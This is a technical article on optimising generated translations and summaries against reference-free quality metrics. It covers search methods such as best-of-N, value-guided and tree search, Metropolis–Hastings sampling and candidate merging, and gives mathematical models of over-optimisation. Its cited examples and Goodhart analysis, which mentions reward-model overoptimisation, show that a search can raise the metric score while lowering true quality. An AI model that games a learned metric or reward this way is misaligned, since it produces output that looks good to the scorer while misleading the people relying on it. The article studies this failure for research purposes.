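# Optimising generated text directly against a learned reference-free metric: how it works and how it can over-optimise

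## What a reference-free metric is and why it can serve as an objective

In text generation tasks like machine translation and summarisation, a program writes a new text from an input, such as a German sentence or a news article. Paying people to judge these texts is slow and expensive, so developers use automatic metrics, which are functions that score each text. Many metrics compare the output with a reference, a human-written model answer for that input. A reference-free metric computes its score from the input and output alone. In translation, it is also called a quality estimation (QE) metric. Because a system already has the input and its own output, it can call the metric during generation and search for the text with the highest score.

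That text can be plainly wrong. In *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) cite a German sentence about a man who is not ill but has "einen mächtigen Kater". *Kater* means both "cat" and "hangover", and the human translator wrote "he only has quite a hangover". They searched for the translation that scores best under Prism-src, a reference-free metric, and got "he has only one powerful cat". The cat translation scores −0.4 and the hangover translation −1.6, where higher is better. In a second sentence, the idiom *mit Mann und Maus* ("with all means available") became "with man and mouse", which scored −0.4 against −4.8 for the human version. Two chosen examples don't show how often this happens, but they do show that when a search picks text for its score, a worse translation can score higher than a better one.

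### References and human ratings

The oldest metrics still in wide use match strings. BLEU measures how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in the reference, and chrF does much the same with sequences of characters. Both are quick to compute but crude. *Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation in Many Languages via Zero-Shot Paraphrasing* (Thompson and Post, 2020) gives an example with the reference "Jason went to school at the University of Madrid". Changing Madrid to Berlin still gets a sentence-level BLEU of 78.3 out of 100, while the correct paraphrase "Jason attended the University of Madrid" gets 41.1. This weakness matters most for strong systems. At the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs yearly public competitions for translation systems and for metrics, BLEU correlated negatively with human judgement in 5 of 18 language pairs when only the top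 four systems in each pair were compared.

Learned metrics, which are trained models, were introduced as a remedy. Most of them learn from ratings that WMT has collected under three protocols, which *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) summarises. In direct assessment, mostly non-expert raters score each translation from 0 to 100. Under MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), professional translators mark every error with a category and a severity; a minor error generally adds 1 point and a major one 5, so lower is better. Under ESA (Error Span Annotation), expert raters mark the errors and their severity, then give an overall score from 0 to 100. Direct assessment is still the largest source of training data, according to *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), although WMT has moved on to the other two protocols.

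### How learned reference-free metrics work

Prism-src, the metric in the hangover example, uses no human ratings at all. Thompson and Post trained one translation model on 99.8 million sentence pairs in 39 languages. To score a translation $y$ of a source text $x$, they step through $y$ token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and record the probability that the model assigns to each token, given the source and the tokens before it. The score is the average log-probability:

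$$\text{Prism-src}(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

With natural logarithms, −0.4 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.67 and −1.6 to about 0.20. So the cat sentence scores higher because a translation model assigns its words higher probability, which is not the same as the sentence being correct.

Thompson and Post found that the metric still outperformed every reference-free entry in the 2019 competition at scoring individual segments (usually single sentences, at the time), even though its underlying model was a mediocre translator. The model trailed the best system by 6.8 BLEU points for English to German and 19.2 for Chinese to English. Conditioning the same model on the reference improved its scoring in every language pair except German to Czech, the only pair in which it translated better than the best competing system. They infer that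 references help the model score systems stronger than itself but are unnecessary for weaker ones.

The larger family consists of regression models that predict a human rating. COMET puts an output layer on top of a pretrained multilingual language model and learns to map a source, a translation and a reference to a score. Its reference-free version, COMET-QE, leaves out the reference. *CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) describes a successor that joins the translation and the source into one sequence, runs it through the language model, takes a weighted sum of the layers, and passes the first token's vector through a small network that outputs one number $\hat{y}$. Training minimises the squared error $\frac{1}{2}(y-\hat{y})^2$ against the human score $y$, and some versions add a loss for labelling individual words as good or bad. Other models in the family have different targets.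 In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022), MBART-QE predicts the variance of the human scores as well as their mean, and OpenKiwi-MQM predicts MQM scores.

CometKiwi led the multilingual entries in the 2022 competition, with a rank correlation of 0.572 between its predictions and direct assessment scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *Scaling up COMETKIWI* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) then used larger models to raise the correlation by up to 10 points on a scale of 100. The predictions are accurate enough to be useful, but their errors are still large enough that a bad text can score well.

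A reference may add little to a model of this kind, such as Google's MetricX. Since *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024), a single hybrid model has been able to score a translation with or without a reference. For MetricX-25, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues also trained separate reference-free and reference-based variants and compared them on 2024 data. On English to German, the reference-free variant ordered pairs of translations as human raters did 55.0% of the time, compared with 55.7% for the reference-based one. On English to Spanish, the reference-free variant was marginally ahead.

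Summarisation needs a different kind of metric because one article has many acceptable summaries. *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) combines a model that writes questions with a model that answers them. To compute precision, it generates questions from the summary, answers them from the source document, and checks whether those answers share words with the ones in the summary. To compute recall, it generates questions from the document and measures how probable it is that the summary contains an answer, giving more weight to the kind of question that human-written summaries tend to answer. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two. Its average correlation with human ratings was 33.5 (out of 100), against 11.8 for the word-overlap metric ROUGE-1 with a single reference. Scialom and colleagues point out that recall only checks whether a question is answerable from the summary,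 so a summary that answers it wrongly still gets credit.

Prompted judges need no specialised training. The evaluator gives a general language model the source, the translation and some instructions, and asks for a score. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) describes a judge that works through a rubric, lists each error with its type and severity, and then outputs a score from 0 to 100. It can do this with or without a reference translation.

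Chat assistants have a similar metric, the reward model, which takes a user's prompt and a response and returns a number. Developers usually train it on comparisons in which people pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Training adjusts the model so that it tends to score the preferred response higher. It can then score a response to a new prompt without a reference answer.

### Which metrics are in use in 2026

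Prompted judges now lead in translation. For its latest metrics competition, WMT (2026) planned baselines that include prompted versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Gemma, along with BLEU, chrF and a 2022 version of COMET, but not Prism-src or COMET-QE. *Hy-MT3* reproduces results from that competition, averaged over eight translation directions. The segment-level column shows how well differences between translations' scores correlate with differences between their human ratings. The system-level column shows how well the metric orders whole translation systems.

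| Metric | Type | Needs a reference | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Prompted judge | No | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Prompted judge | No | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | Regression | Yes | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | String overlap | Yes | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (gemba-poly) | Prompted judge | No | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| CometKiwi-22 | Regression | No | 0.426 | 0.724 |

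The segment-level column matters most for using a metric as an objective, because a search compares different outputs for the same input. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) reports that reference-based baselines beat prompted large language models at this level. The 2026 results reverse this, but two features of the test call for caution. The references were machine translations that people had corrected or software had selected, which may handicap the metrics that rely on them. The test segments also run to several sentences, while CometKiwi-22 was trained on single sentences. The Llama row shows that a prompted judge also needs a good underlying model.

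CometKiwi and MetricX are still in use. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, averaged a larger CometKiwi with two prompted judges and two reference-based metrics. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) observe in *REBEAL* that QE metrics, once used alongside reference-based ones, are increasingly replacing them. As a reason, they point to WMT evaluations in which professionals rated the human references as if they were another system. The references came first in 5 of 6 language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three in 2024.

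### The metric as a generation model

Deutsch and colleagues argue that all of these metrics share a property that reference-based metrics lack. Their argument starts from how a system generates text. A generation model (the generator, from here on) amounts to a function $\theta(x,y)$ that assigns a number to any output $y$ for an input $x$, together with a procedure that looks for the output with the highest number:

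$$f_\theta(x)=\arg\max_{y\in\mathcal{Y}}\ \theta(x,y)$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of all possible texts, which is too large to check in full, so systems approximate. Beam search builds the text from left to right and keeps only the $k$ most probable partial texts at each step. Sampling draws each next token at random according to the model's probabilities, without trying to find the maximum, so it can produce a different candidate on each run.

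Now put a reference-free metric $M(x,y)$ next to $\theta(x,y)$. It takes the same two arguments and returns a number too. It can therefore take the generator's place in the formula:

$$g_M(x)=\arg\max_{y\in\mathcal{Y}}\ M(x,y)$$

By definition, $g_M(x)$ is the output with the highest possible score under the metric. Prism-src can be used directly as a generator, because the metric is itself a translation model and beam search runs on it. The formula also applies to CometKiwi and prompted judges, although they are not meant to generate outputs.

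A highest-scoring text must exist if the length of the text is capped, because $\mathcal{Y}$ is then finite. Scoring every text to find it is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens gives more than $10^{89}$ sequences of 20 tokens. Prism-src's score is a sum over tokens, so a search can discard bad beginnings early, whereas CometKiwi returns a single number for a complete text. Deutsch and colleagues use three approximate procedures, one of which only reorders the candidates that an ordinary generator has proposed.

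They argue that if the ideal system under a metric is already known, a better search is enough to improve the score, without a better translation model. They conclude that the field should keep reference-free metrics for diagnosis and stop measuring progress with them, and they would prefer to spend the money on collecting references. Kim and colleagues' figures weaken the case for collecting references, at least for well-resourced language pairs, because a reference that ranks below the best systems is a doubtful standard for judging them.

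A metric can be maximised because it has the same form as a generator, but this doesn't show whether maximising it does harm. A function that returned the true quality of every translation would also have the form $M(x,y)$, and its maximum would be the best possible translation. Whether maximising a metric does harm depends on how far it departs from true quality among the texts it scores highest, and finding that out requires evidence about particular metrics and particular searches.

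### Why a reference blocks the search

A reference-based metric has the form $M(x,y,y^*)$, where $y^*$ is the reference. For BLEU, a copy of $y^*$ gets the maximum score. But only the evaluator has $y^*$ at test time, so the system cannot compute the score it would need to maximise.

It can guess, though. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding draws a set of candidates $y_1,\dots,y_N$ from the generator and lets them stand in for the missing references. It scores each candidate against the others with a reference-based metric $u$ and keeps the one with the best average:

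$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{y_i}\ \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}u(y_i,y_j)$$

The metric $u$ can be BLEU or a learned metric. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021), for example, applies MBR decoding with neural metrics. A candidate close to most of the others is probably close to what a human translator would write, but this depends on the quality of the candidates. If seven out of ten translations of the *Kater* sentence mention a cat, they score well against one another, and MBR decoding picks one of them over a correct translation that mentions a hangover. MBR decoding thus maximises an estimate of the score that the evaluator will later compute with the real reference. With a reference-free metric, the system needs no estimate because it can compute exactly the same score as the evaluator.

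## How the search for a high-scoring text is carried out

A system that can compute the evaluator's score still has to find the text that maximises it without scoring every possible text. Some metrics let a search skip texts safely. If the score is a sum of log-probabilities, each added token lowers it or leaves it unchanged, because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero. The search can therefore abandon a partial text once its sum falls below that of the best finished text so far, and still find the true maximum. Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues (2021) report in *Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search* that Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne used this shortcut on ordinary translation models. The search still took too much computation to be practical, and for more than half of the inputs the most probable output was an empty sentence. Beam search usually misses that maximum,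 and Stahlberg and Byrne suggest that this is why these models translate well.

Prism-src divides the sum of token log-probabilities by the text's length, so short outputs no longer have a built-in advantage. But this makes it harder to discard low-scoring partial texts early, because a very probable token can raise a low average. Early discarding isn't possible with CometKiwi and prompted judges, which score complete texts. Practical procedures therefore find only an approximate maximum, and they differ mainly in which texts they examine.

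### Beam search on the metric's own model

For Prism-src, Deutsch and colleagues run beam search on the metric's own model, so they need no separate generator or pool of candidates to score. At each step the search extends the $k$ partial translations it has kept, and it finally returns the most probable finished one. This takes roughly $k$ times as much computation as greedy decoding, which picks the single most probable token at every step.

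The procedure is good at finding high-scoring text. In every language pair Deutsch and colleagues tested, its output had a higher Prism-src score than all of the 10 to 20 systems entered in the 2019 WMT competition. But its translations can't be better than those the metric's own model can produce, and that model was a mediocre translator. Searching harder doesn't necessarily help either. When Leblond and colleagues allowed beam search on an English–French translation model 300 model calls per token instead of 10, BLEU fell from 38.95 to 38.45. The method also needs a probability for each token, so it can't be used with regression metrics.

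### Greedy construction of a summary

An extractive summary copies its sentences from the document, so there are far fewer possible outputs. A 30-sentence article has 4,060 possible three-sentence summaries, ignoring order. A program could score them all, but QuestEval has to generate and answer questions for each one. The number of possible summaries also grows quickly with the length of the article and the summary.

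Deutsch and colleagues use a greedy algorithm. It scores each sentence as a one-sentence summary and keeps the best. It then tries adding each remaining sentence, keeps the one that raises the score most, and repeats until the summary has the required length. For a three-sentence summary of the 30-sentence article, that takes 30 + 29 + 28 = 87 metric calls. The algorithm never revisits a choice, so it can miss two sentences that score well together but poorly alone. It still reached higher QuestEval scores than every summarisation system in the two datasets that Deutsch and colleagues used, one with 16 systems and the other with 25.

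Researchers already used almost the same algorithm to prepare training data. The score was usually ROUGE against a human summary, and the selected sentences became labels for training a model to pick sentences itself. A reference-free metric makes this training unnecessary because the algorithm can run directly on a new document.

### Best-of-N and reranking

The most widely applicable procedure treats the metric as a black box. Given an input $x$, a generator $p$ and a metric $M$, best-of-N has three steps:

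1. Draw $N$ candidates $y_1,\dots,y_N$ from $p(\cdot\mid x)$.
2. Compute $M(x,y_i)$ for each candidate.
3. Return the candidate with the highest score.

Suppose the input is "Er hat nur einen mächtigen Kater", a shortened version of the hangover sentence. The candidates and scores in this table are invented.

| Draw | Candidate | Metric score | Winner so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | He just has a powerful cat. | 0.71 | Draw 1 |
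| 2 | He only has a bad hangover. | 0.78 | Draw 2 |
| 3 | He has just a mighty hangover. | 0.74 | Draw 2 |
| 4 | All he has is a massive hangover. | 0.81 | Draw 4 |
| 5 | He only has one mighty tomcat. | 0.83 | Draw 5 |

The returned text mentions a cat with $N=1$, a hangover with $N=4$, and a tomcat with $N=5$. As $N$ grows, the winning score never falls, but the quality of the winning text can rise or fall.

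Best-of-N needs $N$ generated texts and $N$ metric calls. MBR decoding on the same pool compares every candidate with every other, which for 512 candidates means 261,632 comparisons instead of 512 scores. In practice, generation may still take most of the time. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Quit While You're Ahead*, timed MBR decoding with 512 candidates from three current translation models. Generation took 53.52 seconds per segment on average, and the comparisons took 1.40 seconds. However, they used fairly small metrics and left out MetricX because running it at that scale would have taken too much computation. A prompted judge is slower still, especially if it picks the winner by comparing candidates in pairs.

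The candidates can also come from a beam search list, which is usually called reranking. Deutsch and colleagues optimise COMET-QE this way. For German to English, they took the final beam of a strong 2019 system and picked the translation with the highest COMET-QE score. Their selected translations averaged 0.478, compared with 0.347 for the best competition entry under that metric.

Beam lists tend to contain near-copies of one translation, so the metric has few distinct candidates to score. Sampling gives more variety, and a temperature setting controls how much. Raising the temperature flattens the distribution over tokens, so less probable ones are drawn more often. Leblond and colleagues found almost no variety at 0.5 or below and nonsensical output at 1 or above, with the best results at 0.75. The right setting depends on the model, though, and Chen and colleagues sampled at 1.2.

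The gains also shrink as $N$ grows. Leblond and colleagues measured this with Multilingual BERTScore, a reference-free metric of their own. It represents each token of the source and the translation as a vector, matches each token with its most similar counterpart, and averages the similarities. For English to French, one sample scored 82.94 on average, the best of 10 scored 85.35, and the best of 100 scored 86.44, so the second tenfold increase raised the score by less than half as much as the first. Human reference translations scored 82.83, slightly below even a single sample. Leblond and colleagues call the metric imperfect and suspect that it favours word-for-word translation.

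### Stopping before the budget runs out

If most of the gain comes early, a system can save time by not drawing all $N$ candidates. Chen and colleagues' method, QUIT, draws eight at a time and records the best metric score after each batch. If the highest and lowest scores recorded over a window of $w$ batches differ by at most 0.001, it stops and returns the best-scoring candidate so far. Otherwise it starts a new window, up to a limit of 512 candidates.

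With a reference-free metric, a new candidate doesn't change the scores of earlier ones, so the recorded value changes only when a new candidate scores highest. With $w=8$, the search therefore stops once a window of 64 candidates has produced almost no improvement. It stopped after about 130 candidates on average and ran 3.4 to 4.1 times as fast as the full search. MBR decoding sped up less because each new candidate also serves as a stand-in reference, which changes all the earlier scores.

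Stopping early can only lower the selection metric or leave it unchanged. On the 2024 WMT test set, the selection metric, CometKiwi, fell for all three translation models, but ChrF++, a string-matching metric that also counts whole words, rose for all three (for Tencent's Hy-MT2, from 47.67 to 48.54). A prompted judge gave better scores to two of the three. Over-optimisation in the later draws would produce this pattern, although Chen and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because two learned reference-based metrics barely moved for two of the models and got slightly worse for the third, and the gains on the 2025 test set were smaller and less consistent.

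The stopping signal also only weakly predicts how much the translation's quality would have changed if the search had continued. Chen and colleagues tested how well it ranks cases by this change, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. The average for reference-free reranking was about 0.16. The method also assumes that the search keeps its old candidates when it adds new ones, which is true of sampling but not of beam search.

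### Scoring partial texts

Best-of-N cannot repair a mistake that all the candidates share. *Quality-Aware Decoding* (Koneru, Huck and colleagues, 2025) gives an English-to-German example in which the translation of "Department of Homeland Security" should begin "Ministerium für Innere Sicherheit". The translation model's top five next tokens included two correct ways to start *Innere*, "Inn" and "Inner", but they split the probability between them. The wrong lower-case "inn" ranked above both, and all 25 beam candidates contained an error. The probabilities of competing tokens must sum to 1, whereas two good continuations can both have a high quality score. Applying a metric when choosing that token could therefore have prevented the error.

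Ordinary metrics are badly suited to scoring partial translations, because they are trained on ratings of finished ones. If the source is a full sentence and the translation so far is "He only", it deserves a terrible score as a finished text because it omits nearly everything, but it may be a perfect beginning. The search needs an estimate of how good the translation can still become, which the training ratings don't measure. CometKiwi also has to recompute everything for each new token, because it processes the whole text in both directions, whereas a left-to-right model can store its earlier work.

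Leblond and colleagues train a value network, a model that estimates from a partial translation what score the finished one will get. They first train an ordinary translation model, use it to translate the source sentences in its training data, and score each finished translation with the metric. They then train a new network on these examples to imitate the translation model's token probabilities and to predict the final score from every partial version of each translation.

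Value-guided beam search adds the prediction to the usual ranking. With $\pi$ for the translation model, $v$ for the value network and $\lambda$ for the weight on the value, a partial translation of $t$ tokens gets the score

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{t}\log\pi(y_1\dots y_t\mid x)+\lambda\,v(x,y_1\dots y_t)$$

For English to French, raising $\lambda$, the weight on the value network's prediction, from 0 to 0.95 raised Multilingual BERTScore from 84.41 to 85.55. At $\lambda=1$, where the search ignores probability, the score fell to 79.30. The value network was trained only on prefixes of ordinary translations, and even a 5% weight on probability probably keeps the search among texts for which its predictions are meaningful. With a beam of size $k$, the search requires $k$ model calls per token to obtain the next-token probabilities and $k^2$ to evaluate the possible extensions. A budget of 50 calls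 per token therefore allows a beam of about seven.

Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind DeepMind's Go programs, looks further ahead. Before choosing each token, it builds a tree of possible continuations through a fixed number of simulations. A simulation starts from the current partial translation $s$ and moves down the tree, each time taking the token $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

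Here $Q(s,a)$ is the current estimate of the score that token $a$ leads to, $N(s,a)$ counts how often earlier simulations took it, and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours tokens that have a high probability under the translation model but that the search has rarely tried. When the simulation reaches a continuation that is not yet in the tree, the network estimates its value, and the search uses that value to update the estimates for every token on the path. After the last simulation, the search chooses one token and starts again from there.

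Estimates are commonly updated either by averaging the values found further down the search tree or by keeping the highest. Averaging limits the effect of outlier predictions. For English to German, however, Leblond and colleagues scored 84.97 by keeping the highest value and committing to the token with the best estimate, compared with 83.76 by averaging and committing to the most-visited token. Averaging worked better for BLEU, where the value network has to infer the reference from the source and its predictions were too inaccurate to rely on so heavily.

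The next table compares the procedures' Multilingual BERTScores for English to French. The budget is the number of model calls per output token, which for best-of-N is roughly the number of candidates.

| Calls per token | Beam search on probability | Value-guided beam search | Tree search | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.36 | 85.38 | 85.76 | 85.35 |
| 50 | 84.46 | 85.80 | 86.31 | 86.12 |
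| 100 | 84.48 | 85.78 | 86.51 | 86.44 |
| 200 | 84.48 | 85.77 | 86.62 | 86.76 |
| 300 | 84.49 | 85.79 | 86.66 | 86.90 |

Tree search works best for small budgets, but best-of-N, a far simpler method, overtakes it at 200 calls per token. Best-of-N does better because it ranks candidates with the real metric. When Leblond and colleagues ranked the same kind of candidates with the value network instead, the score at 300 calls dropped to 86.33. Tree search can also use the real metric if each simulation completes the translation greedily and scores the result. This gave the highest scores in their main comparison, including 86.87 for English to French, but each simulation has to generate a whole translation.

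Koneru and colleagues score a partial translation without predicting how it will turn out. Their model labels each token Good or Bad based on the source and the translation up to that point, so a fragment with no errors scores well no matter how much is still missing. They train the model on WMT's MQM data, in which professional translators have marked the errors.

The marked spans are too coarse to use directly. If a system translates "Ich spiele Tennis" as "I played Tennis", the translator marks "played". But its first token, "pla", could also be the start of the correct word "play". Koneru and colleagues therefore leave the tokens inside a marked span out of training, except for the last one, which they label Bad. During generation, a partial translation of $n$ tokens gets the score

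$$\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)+\frac{1-\alpha}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(\text{Good}_t\mid y_{\le t},x)$$

The first term is the translation model's average log-probability, and the second is the average log-probability of the label Good. Evaluating every word in the vocabulary would be too slow, so the search scores only the five most probable extensions of each of its five beams and keeps the best five of those 25.

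Koneru and colleagues compared their method with generating 25 beam candidates and reranking them with XCOMET-XL, a larger relative of COMET, run without references. Their method improved the error score under reference-based MetricX, where lower is better, from 2.37 to 2.12 for English to German, but only from 2.30 to 2.26 for Chinese to English. Length seems to explain much of the difference, since the German test set consists of paragraphs and the Chinese one of sentences. When they split the German paragraphs into sentences, their method's advantage under another metric shrank from 1.16 points to 0.38. In a long text, beam search has many more chances to discard a good beginning, which reranking can't recover.

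The method is estimated to double generation time and to need extra memory for the second model. The token-level model's scores also agree less with human ratings than those of a metric that scores the finished text. Their rank correlation with human ratings was 0.26, compared with 0.31 for a COMET-QE model and 0.13 for the translation model's own probabilities.

### Sampling in proportion to the score

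All the procedures so far try to find a single winner. If the metric makes a mistake about one text and scores it far too high, that text wins. Faria, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *QUEST*, draw many texts instead, so that better-scoring ones appear more often. The target distribution is

$$P_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\left(M(x,y)/\beta\right)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\left(M(x,y')/\beta\right)}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the score affects a text's probability. At $\beta=0.2$, a text that scores 0.4 higher than another is $e^2\approx7.4$ times as likely. As $\beta$ approaches zero, nearly all the probability moves to the highest-scoring text, so sampling approaches maximisation.

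Nobody can compute the sum in the denominator, which runs over all possible texts. Faria and colleagues use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which only needs the ratio between two texts' probabilities, and there the denominator cancels. The algorithm starts with an ordinary translation $y$ from the generator and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a random position in the current translation.
2. Keep everything before that position and let the generator rewrite the rest, which gives a new translation $y'$.
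3. Move to $y'$ with the probability below, or else stay with $y$.

$$\min\left\{1,\ \exp\left(\frac{M(x,y')-M(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\frac{q(y\mid y')}{q(y'\mid y)}\right\}$$

Here $q(y'\mid y)$ is the probability of proposing $y'$ when the current text is $y$. The generator proposes probable wordings more often, and the last factor corrects for this, so in the long run only the metric determines how often each text appears.

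It is important to rewrite all the text after a chosen point rather than a single token. Faria and colleagues generated 25,000 proposals for one example, and replacing single tokens almost always lowered the score, while rewriting the rest of the text raised it about half the time.

A run of 128 steps generates about half as many tokens as 128 independent samples, because each rewrite keeps part of the text. It still took six hours for 2,000 inputs, against one hour for independent sampling, because the steps must run one after another and each one calls a large version of CometKiwi. The search also tends to get stuck, because once the current text scores well, a rewrite that starts near its beginning is rarely good enough to replace it. Most accepted changes are therefore close to the end.

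Faria and colleagues checked the results using XCOMET-XL with references. Across four translation directions and two generators, QUEST offered a better combination of quality and variety than ordinary sampling in six of eight settings. It did worse from German to English, especially on longer passages, even though its CometKiwi scores were higher in every setting. Faria and colleagues think the more likely reason is that CometKiwi is unreliable on long passages because it was not trained on texts of that length, though the search may also have needed more steps.

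Another target multiplies $\exp(M(x,y)/\beta)$ by the generator's probability for the text. In a preliminary comparison, it produced text of about the same quality with slightly less variety. Soft best-of-N applies a similar idea to a fixed pool, choosing a text at random with a probability that increases with its score.

### Merging parts of several candidates

Sometimes every candidate has a different flaw. *Don't Rank, Combine! Combining Machine Translation Hypotheses Using Quality Estimation* (Vernikos and Popescu-Belis, 2024) gives the example of a headline about a fire. One candidate has "Fire in French chemical plant", where "at" would be more idiomatic. Another has "at" but says the fire was "cleared" instead of "extinguished". Best-of-N selects one whole candidate, so choosing either of these leaves a flaw in the output.

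The QE-fusion method starts with the candidate that CometKiwi scores highest. It compares this text with the other candidates and lists the places where they differ, along with the alternative wordings. At the first such place, it tries each alternative and scores the resulting texts. It keeps the best few, moves on to the next place, and finally returns the version with the highest score. A genetic algorithm searches more widely by recombining and altering candidates over many rounds.

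QE-fusion's running time grows linearly with the number of candidates and is about five times that of reranking. In tests with six language models and pools of five candidates, QE-fusion had the best result in 51 of 56 comparisons with other methods. Half of those comparisons used COMET-22, which is closely related to CometKiwi, and the other half used BLEURT, a learned reference-based metric outside that family. Vernikos and Popescu-Belis had no human ratings yet, so they could not rule out that the merged texts had flaws that both metrics miss. This matters because no model generated the merged texts as a whole, and only CometKiwi checks whether a phrase from one candidate fits grammatically into another.

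### How far each search can move from the generator

Most learned metrics are trained on ratings of existing systems' translations. The further a search moves from such translations, the less evidence the training data provides about whether the score is right. Search procedures differ widely in how far they can move from them.

Best-of-N can only select an output that the generator produces in one of $N$ draws. If a certain kind of error appears in a fraction $p$ of ordinary samples, it therefore appears in at most a fraction $Np$ of the selected outputs. With 512 candidates, an error that occurs once in a million samples is selected for at most about one in 2,000 inputs, however much the metric overrates it. Reranking a beam list usually restricts the choice even more, since the list contains only texts to which the generator assigns very high probability.

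Guidance during generation has no such limit, because small departures accumulate. If the search takes a token with a probability of 5% at ten places in a sentence, each choice is unremarkable, but ordinary sampling would make all ten only about once in ten trillion attempts. The probability term in the ranking discourages such texts, so its weight matters more than the number of texts examined. That weight was only 5% in Leblond and colleagues' best English–French setting.

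QE-fusion also combines wordings from different candidates. If five candidates differ in six places, with three wordings at each, there are 729 possible texts, although the search examines only some of them. Every phrase in the merged text comes from the generator, but the generator may not have produced them in that combination. When QE-fusion merged candidates from a pool of five, more than half of the resulting translations did not appear among 200 ordinary samples.

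In principle, QUEST can move furthest from the generator's usual output, because its target distribution does not include the generator's probabilities. In practice, it stays near ordinary translations because the run is short and every proposal still comes from the generator. Even so, Faria and colleagues found that many of its outputs were missing from a separate set of 512 ordinary samples.

Greedy extraction and beam search on Prism-src don't use a separate generator. Greedy extraction can select sentences poorly, but every sentence comes from the article. Beam search on Prism-src returns the text to which the metric's own model assigns the highest probability, regardless of what another translation system would have produced. The number of candidates is therefore a fair way to compare optimisation pressure only between best-of-N runs. A program that merges five candidates puts far more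 pressure on the metric than one that picks one of the five.

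## Mathematical arguments: why a selected score overstates quality

Even if a metric's errors average zero across everything the generator might produce for a sentence, the metric will overrate the selected candidates on average. This is because a candidate that it overrates is more likely to be selected than an equally good one that it underrates. The tomcat translation in the last section's invented example was selected in this way.

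The size of the effect depends on how much quality and error vary. The simplest model treats a candidate's metric score $S$ as a sum:

$$S=Q+E$$

Here $Q$ is the candidate's true quality and $E$ is the metric's error, both measured relative to the average candidate for the same input. An error that raises every candidate's score equally doesn't matter, because it can't change which one is selected.

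### Independent Gaussian errors

Assume that $Q$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed, with variances $\sigma_Q^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$. The score is then also normal, with variance $\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2$. Let $m_N$ be the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, which is about 1.77 for 16 draws and 3.25 for 1,024. The winner's expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[S_{\text{win}}]=m_N\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

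For normal variables, a candidate with score $s$ has an expected quality of $s\,\sigma_Q^2/(\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2)$. Best-of-N looks at nothing but the score, so this also holds for the winner:

$$\mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{win}}]=m_N\,\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}}$$

If both variances are 1 and $N=16$, the expected score is $1.77\times\sqrt2\approx2.50$ and the expected quality is half of that, about 1.25. With 1,024 candidates, the figures are 4.59 and 2.30, so the gap between score and quality grows from 1.25 to 2.30. In this model, adding candidates always raises expected quality, but by less than it raises the expected score.

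*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) calls this effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Selecting for a higher score raises both quality and error, in proportion to their variances. If this were the only effect, quality would always rise with the score, but the paper's experiments include cases where quality falls as the score rises.

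The same formula roughly estimates how the quality gain from selection depends on a metric's accuracy. If $\rho$ is the correlation between score and quality among the candidates for one input, the selected candidate's expected quality is $\rho\,m_N$ standard deviations above average. At $N=16$, the segment-level correlations in the 2026 WMT results would give a gain of 1.30 standard deviations for Gemini 3.6 Flash ($\rho=0.736$) and 0.75 for CometKiwi-22 ($\rho=0.426$). Both gains are probably too high, because WMT compares different systems' translations, which tend to vary more than one generator's samples.

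The overstatement also depends on how the metric is scaled. For a regression metric like CometKiwi, the prediction that minimises the squared error is the average quality of all the texts the metric can't tell apart. If a metric reached that minimum, its score would equal the winner's expected quality, at least for texts like those in its training data. In the Gaussian example, this means halving every score. The same candidates would still win, so the output would be no better, but its score would no longer overstate its quality.

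### A rare failure at the top

Quality can fall only if the metric misranks the highest-scoring texts. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is bad but scores above all the others. The chance that a pool of $N$ contains at least one such candidate is $1-0.999^N$, and whenever it does, a bad candidate is selected.

The table adds this failure to the Gaussian example with equal variances. The bad candidates in it are five standard deviations below average quality, an invented figure.

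| $N$ | Expected quality without the failure | Chance that a bad candidate wins | Expected quality with the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.6% | 1.15 |
| 64 | 1.66 | 6.2% | 1.24 |
| 256 | 2.00 | 22.6% | 0.42 |
| 1,024 | 2.30 | 64.1% | −2.38 |

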